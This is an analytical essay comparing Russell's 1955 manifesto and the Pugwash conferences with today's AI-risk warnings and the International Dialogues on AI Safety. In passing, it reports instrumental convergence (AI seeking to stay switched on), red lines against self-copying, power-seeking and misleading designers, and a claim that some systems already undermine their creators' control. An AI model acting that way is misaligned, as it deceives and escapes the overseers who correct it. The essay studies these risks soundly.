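Russell claimed that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". The most widely used figures on AI risk come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, some of whom were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 responses. A mean so far above the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. The figures are getting old for such a fast-moving field, but *Large language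 models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses them as its human benchmark.

These answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not that knowledge causes the worry. Before the public event at Harvard, the audience gave a median of about 50 per cent. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the question differed slightly, so the gap is only weak evidence against Russell's claim.

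Better evidence for him comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts that also asked what they knew about safety research. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, so the concern may have come first. The survey also tested familiarity with concepts that worried researchers developed, and someone could understand AI systems well and have sound reasons for doubt without knowing those terms. Even so, 78 per cent of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

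Researchers can be concerned about catastrophe and still worry more about other things. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns and found that the existential threat was not the main one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent. A five-year horizon favours dangers that already exist, but Russell could not have written that the experts agreed if their answers had varied this much.

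Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that knowledge leads to alarm. He did not sign the October letter, and has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk. The two sides may agree about much of what happened, since the letter attributes the incidents to inadequately secured test environments and recommends better ones. They disagree about whether more capable systems will make such failures much harder to prevent. LeCun rejects the letter's diagnosis of the risk, unlike Hahn, who refused to sign the manifesto but accepted most of its content.

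Physicists in 1955 could also check Russell's warning, which is not yet possible with warnings about superintelligence. He named fallout as the path to extinction, whereas the 2023 sentence includes no path. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, raised the same objection to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that it speculated about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen, and that such vagueness drew attention away from more urgent harms. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still important to know whether most researchers were concerned.

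Grace's reply works for a survey but is less convincing for a public warning, because a warning that only reports alarm gives readers no argument. Naming a mechanism would not have made the sentence right, but it would have let others check it. Because Russell named fallout, other scientists could measure it and correct his overestimate. The October letter can be checked in the same way, since anyone can examine a disclosed break-in and ask whether isolation would have stopped it.

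### Would a secret builder win?

Russell's argument against relying on bans seems to apply to AI with little change. If two countries agree not to build superintelligence and one builds it in secret, the honest country may lose everything. *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed by early August 2026, describes the same pressure even without a ban. It says each company and country faces strong competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" its work, according to the text thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

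The temptation to cheat depends on how likely the builder thinks a loss of control is. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 points, losing it at −10, a disaster with uncontrolled AI at −100, and mutual restraint at 0. If it builds alone in secret and the chance of disaster is *q*, it can expect 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* points, or 10 − 110*q*. This beats mutual restraint only when *q* is below about 9 per cent. The government would therefore cheat if it accepted the researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent, but not if it accepted their mean of about 16 per cent.

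The calculation changes if the second government thinks its rival is already building. It then expects −24.4 points from staying out, because it will probably lose the race and may suffer the disaster anyway. If joining gives it an even chance of winning, the gains and losses from the race cancel out, and it will join unless doing so raises the risk of disaster above 24.4 per cent. The payoffs are invented, but they show why fear of AI is not enough to stop a race, since even a worried government needs some way of knowing that its rival has stopped.

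*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. The organisers of the red lines call suggest an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. Inspectors could look for the huge data centres needed to train the most advanced models, which are full of specialised chips that few companies can make. But software is much easier to copy than enriched uranium, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Inspectors might also learn commercial and military secrets, which gives both sides a reason to keep them out.

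The red lines campaign cites the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as proof that rivals can agree. The treaties also show how much depends on inspection. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme. The chemical weapons treaty created a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. Neither treaty fully answers Russell's point about wartime. Parties to an AI agreement would need to detect each other's violations early enough to respond, and nobody knows how many months of warning they would need.

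Another reply is that the secret builder would win nothing. According to the summary of his study in Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that superintelligent systems would "absorb power, not grant it". The institute adds in its newsletter that aligning AI with human values would not be enough, because people would also need guaranteed control, which no company has achieved. If Aguirre is right, superintelligence resembles the hydrogen bomb as the manifesto describes it, because no step towards it could bring either side victory.

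This would be a strong argument if governments believed it, but they have less reason to than their predecessors had in 1955. By then both blocs had tested thermonuclear weapons and seen their effects. Nobody has built a superintelligence and lost control of it, and a government may trust its own engineers to do better than its rival's. Willison (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that authoritarian states might overtake the United States and build stronger models. That warning rests on the assumption that a more powerful model strengthens the government that controls it, at least up to some level. If so, a country has good reason to get as close to the forbidden level as it can, and nobody can say exactly where that level is.

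### Shared danger and unequal gains

The manifesto's appeal to self-interest worked because a nuclear war offered so little to either side. AI offers a great deal to the people who build it, even if the worst outcome would kill them too. Executives might accept a 5 per cent chance of their own deaths in return for enormous wealth or a cure for a disease, which would impose the same risk on everyone else. Countries without AI companies would share that risk but receive much less of the profit. The Rome Declaration acknowledges that the concentration of AI in a few countries and corporations creates "limited incentives for cooperation", and it proposes sharing the benefits, but it does not say how much the leading companies and countries would have to give away.

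The Pro-Human AI Declaration treats unequal gains as a political conflict. It describes a "race to replace" people and proposes liability for developers, criminal penalties for some executives and no superintelligence until the public accepts it. According to Hardin, its endorsers include the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, trade unions and evangelical leaders. Russell would have wanted such a range of political opinion. But most of the coalition is American, and agreement among Americans would not reassure a Chinese government that fears falling behind. The coalition could help pass an American law, but persuading two rival powers to act together is a different task.

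Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei all signed the 2023 sentence while their companies were building the technology it warned about. Their signatures can be read as an admission against their own interests, which would make the warning more believable. A sceptic may suspect that talk of extinction advertises the power of their products, or invites rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. That suspicion does not apply to the many academics who signed, and people can sincerely fear what they are building, as Kurchatov did. The better objection is that the executives gave up almost nothing by signing, since the sentence did not require them to change what they were doing.

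*Pacing the Frontier* came closer to calling for a change. It urges the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow automated AI research if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Altman said that pacing development was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Like Russell's duellists, the companies say they could stop only if everyone stopped together. But unlike the duellists, who had nothing to gain by continuing, an AI company can keep earning money from each new model until the others agree to stop.

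## From a statement to private talks: Pugwash and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Russell's duellists and today's AI companies both need to find out what a rival would accept before they commit themselves. A public appeal does not help with this, because it is a fixed text addressed to everybody and nobody has to answer it. Diplomats in official talks do answer each other, but they speak for their governments and cannot easily take back a position. A third option is Track II dialogue, in which people from rival countries meet unofficially and speak only for themselves. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) notes that participants may still have close contacts in government. Talks that serving officials attend in an unofficial capacity are usually called Track 1.5.

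Scientists may be well suited to such talks. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that they are comfortable with uncertainty and scrutiny, while political leaders are under more pressure to sound certain. But a Track II meeting cannot commit anyone to anything. Its ideas matter only if somebody with power adopts them, and that person may prefer not to say where they came from.

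### From New Delhi to Nova Scotia

The conference that the manifesto called for took place two years later. The organisers accepted Nehru's offer and sent out invitations for New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell cancelled the meeting after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. When the situation calmed down, Indian support was no longer available, so the organisers cabled Cyrus Eaton to ask whether his offer to pay anonymously still stood. He agreed at once and lent a seaside house that he kept for scholars in his birthplace, Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

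In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash. Four were from the Soviet Union, according to Kraft and Sachse (2020) in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, and the physicist Zhou Peiyuan came from China. Neither country had supplied any signatories in 1955. Only four of the manifesto's signatories attended: Muller, Powell, Rotblat and Yukawa.

Rotblat and Rabinowitch had drafted the agenda by 1955, while they were still planning a conference of their own. Its three items were the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, the international control of nuclear energy, and the responsibility of scientists. It did not include the abolition of war, which the manifesto had made the central question, although the conference repeated the demand for abolition in its statement.

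Rotblat recalls that the organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants agreed on most of the agenda and decided unanimously to continue. He credits their scientific training. About 70 per cent were physicists, and they knew and trusted one another's work. Kraft and Sachse, who are more sceptical, write that the leaders of Pugwash knew scientists could not really put national loyalties aside. The idea that they could was still useful to the leaders, because it gave people a reason to come and a basis for trust.

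### Three kinds of meeting

The new organisation had no written constitution. A committee of five, including Russell, Rotblat and the Soviet physicist Skobeltzyn, decided whom to invite. Participants represented only themselves, and the organisers kept journalists out, especially when the subject was current policy.

The purpose of the meetings was less clear. Rotblat and Rabinowitch saw three possibilities: large meetings that would issue resolutions to the world, smaller ones where scientists would clarify their own thinking, and still smaller ones on immediate political problems, meant to influence governments. They surveyed British and American scientists, and only a few of those who replied wanted large public meetings. When the committee met in London that December, the physicist Leo Szilard argued for the meetings aimed at governments, while Rabinowitch preferred those for scientists'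 own thinking. After two days of heated debate, the committee decided to alternate between the two. The meetings Rabinowitch preferred later became the annual conference, and Szilard's became small workshops, up to ten a year.

Pugwash rarely held public meetings. The best known took place in Vienna in September 1958, when nearly 10,000 people heard ten scientists speak and thousands more later endorsed the declaration. Otherwise, Pugwash had largely abandoned the manifesto's method of appealing to the public within three years of the launch. Kraft and Sachse call Pugwash "avowedly elitist" because it worked by getting ideas quietly to people in government.

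### Was Pugwash a Soviet tool?

Western critics had some grounds for calling Pugwash an instrument of Soviet propaganda. The Soviet government was campaigning for nuclear disarmament abroad while it built up its own arsenal, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had a large say in who attended. Guest and colleagues, drawing on the historian Paul Rubinson, report that Pugwash also seems to have lost credibility in the United States because people there thought Eaton, who had funded it, was biased towards communism. President Johnson's administration later avoided Pugwash for fear of political attacks.

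Pugwash's leaders took the charge seriously. They tried to invite Western scientists from both the left and the right, and they were careful with the word "peace", which Western readers associated with Moscow. Burhop, who had carried messages between Russell and Joliot-Curie, stepped back because of his left-wing reputation.

The best evidence for their independence is that Pugwash refused a Soviet request in 1960. The Soviet government was planning a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates. Some committee members were inclined to accept because the congress had the same stated aim as Pugwash. Rotblat objected that the congress was an obvious propaganda exercise and that attending would discredit them in the West, and the committee turned down the request. Topchiev, a Communist Party member, then took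 Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal.

This story is Rotblat's own account, and it reflects well on him. It also partly supports the critics, because the head of the Soviet group did present his government's request to the committee. But the committee was free to refuse, and Topchiev evidently thought Pugwash was useful to his country only if the West believed in it. Rotblat adds that Western governments later tried to use Pugwash too.

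### Treaties and channels

Admirers credit Pugwash with several treaties. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, names the partial ban on nuclear tests (1963), the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), the treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles (1972) and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics". The prize does not show that those efforts caused any particular treaty, and Kraft and Sachse call the influence of Pugwash on governments a "thorny question".

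Historians can follow a few particular channels, and the results are mixed:

- **Nuclear tests.** At the London conference of September 1962, Soviet and American scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground explosions. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. But the two governments could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty of 1963 left underground tests alone, so it needed no stations.
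- **Missile defence.** In 1964 the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann told a Pugwash conference in India that defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Soviet participants disagreed. Eight years later their government signed a treaty based on much the same reasoning, though the cost of such defences and the American technical lead also gave it reasons to sign.
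- **Vietnam.** In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, used a French scientist he knew through Pugwash to carry messages between Washington and Hanoi. The attempt failed within months.

The first case is the best documented. An idea went from a Pugwash meeting to a head of government in about three months, but the treaty did not use it. In the second, the idea entered a treaty, but Pugwash's contribution is harder to determine. This evidence suggests that Pugwash helped each side understand the other's arguments earlier than it otherwise would have, but it does not show that there would have been no treaties without Pugwash.

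Personal connections made a difference. Jerome Wiesner attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow at the end of 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser early in 1961. According to Rotblat, several Soviet participants also had influence with their leaders.

### Five meetings on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) explains that the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, started in 2023 as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and has since become independent.

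The Ditchley statement, printed in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), had 19 signatories. It warned that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The signatories wanted developers to register models above a certain capability and submit to independent audits. They also proposed red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

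The Beijing meeting of March 2024 specified the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
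4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The statement also compares AI with the Cold War, when "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". It does not name Pugwash, and it presents as settled a causal claim that historians find hard to establish.

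In September 2024 the group met in Venice to work out how to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for agreements on emergency preparedness and research on verifying claims about AI safety. It asks developers of the most capable models to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that a design is safe. It also urges states to cooperate on safety, separately from their competition over AI's capabilities.

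Two versions of the Venice text circulate. In one, the new research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development, while in the version Gardels printed, the target is a third. The participants evidently did not easily agree on the figure that appeared in both earlier statements.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with AI deception. Its central claim, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, was that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The signatories called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

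The fifth meeting was held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) gives the full text of the declaration, in which the signatories predict that criminals, terrorists and even individuals with little capacity of their own will gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and that biological weapons will follow more slowly. They ask for tests before release, backed by a "legal compact", and for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility.

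The requests in the London statement are probably easier to agree on than those in the earlier statements. Neither government wants a criminal gang to be able to shut down its hospitals, and each can act against that danger without accepting limits on its own military use of AI. The statement still mentions loss of control, but as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

Together, the statements also suggest that the red lines have done little to restrain developers. By July 2025 the signatories were describing deceptive behaviour close to what the fifth line forbids. By April 2026 they were writing that some systems could carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, which is close to what the fourth line forbids.

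### Pugwash as a model

Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, explicitly compares IDAIS to Pugwash. He begins with the manifesto, goes on to the 1957 conference and its treaties, and then presents IDAIS as "a similarly urgent exchange across divides". He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a detached observer.

Fynn Heide provides a more practical connection. He helped develop the Ditchley meeting and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum with Conor McGurk, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. He also co-wrote the 2023 guide with Guest and colleagues, which appeared on the same day as the Ditchley statement. The guide looks for lessons in earlier meetings between scientists and relies on Pugwash more than on any other case. It draws on Pugwash in advising organizers to encourage social contact and to treat the talks as a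 joint search for the truth. It treats Eaton's funding of Pugwash as a warning and recommends money from foundations without strong political associations. It also notes that the precedent is old and that Chinese scientists had little part in Pugwash during the Cold War.

The guide recommends that participants never reveal who said what. Its advice is less definite on whether to publish participants' names or a statement. Publication could create common knowledge that experts in both countries are worried, but secrecy might make it easier for some people to attend. IDAIS publishes both names and statements.

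### Where the two differ

Russell published one appeal and the private talks came afterwards, whereas IDAIS holds private talks first and publishes a statement after each meeting. It combines in a few days three activities that Pugwash separated. In Beijing, for example, the scientists discussed research, agreed on a public text and then met senior officials. Publishing a statement each time keeps the series in the news and gives participants something to hand to a minister. But Pugwash's workshops did not have to produce a resolution, and having to sign a joint text by the end of a meeting leaves participants less time to explore their disagreements. Those who cannot criticise their own government in public may also avoid a subject altogether.

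Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs, as Soviet participants were at Pugwash. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, is in their description a quasi-government organisation that also develops advanced models. The Chinese signatories have included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. An executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, so IDAIS sometimes comes close to Track 1.5.

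Companies matter much more to IDAIS than they did to Pugwash. In 1957 governments owned the bombs, and the only businessman with a large role in Pugwash was its funder. Today companies build most of the advanced AI systems, so a dialogue needs them if it is to include people who could act on its advice. The head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody listed with a post at OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the first four statements. Some of these signatories work for companies that compete to build the technology, whereas Gardels places his hopes in "disinterested scientists" who know it from the inside.

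Safety is also harder to discuss without revealing technical secrets in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Pugwash scientists could discuss how to detect an explosion without explaining how to build a bomb, but research on controlling an AI model often draws on the same knowledge as research on making it more capable. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest rules against sharing technical details and a focus on conceptual questions. They do not consider the danger of leaks very large, because researchers who want to share such knowledge can already publish it.

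They are more worried that talk of catastrophe will make AI sound worth having. They report that contacts in policy and research have repeatedly seen warnings about AI make listeners want their own group to develop it faster. Pugwash had less of this problem because governments in 1957 already knew that hydrogen bombs were powerful.

### Has IDAIS changed policy?

The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from the organisers. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but names none of them. In Shanghai, the scientists again presented their text to senior officials and company executives. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* adds that Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

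Chinese leaders have since used similar language. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for risk warnings and emergency response systems, which resemble requests made in Venice. But MIRI, an American research institute, dates China's interest in global AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue. Chinese leaders also hear from other scientists. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and has warned about self-improving AI, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements.

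IDAIS may have had more influence on other scientists. Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi all signed the Beijing red lines before supporting the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

Official contacts between the United States and China grew in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China, in its account of the meeting, called for AI to be kept "always under human control".

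The incident channel resembles what IDAIS had asked for. The Venice statement called for safety authorities to report incidents to one another, and the London statement for leading AI countries to share information about threats. But no public evidence seems to connect the agreements to IDAIS, and the break-ins that American AI companies disclosed during 2026 gave the two governments a more obvious reason to want such a channel. A dialogue can also precede official talks without having caused them. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue, but Biden and Xi had agreed to those talks in November 2023.

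IDAIS's connection to Washington looks especially weak. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but none with serving American officials. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that the American speaker at a 2026 United Nations dialogue on AI was a White House adviser who emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. Wiesner went from Pugwash's Moscow conference to a job advising the president. No American signatory of the first four IDAIS statements is known to have made a similar move.
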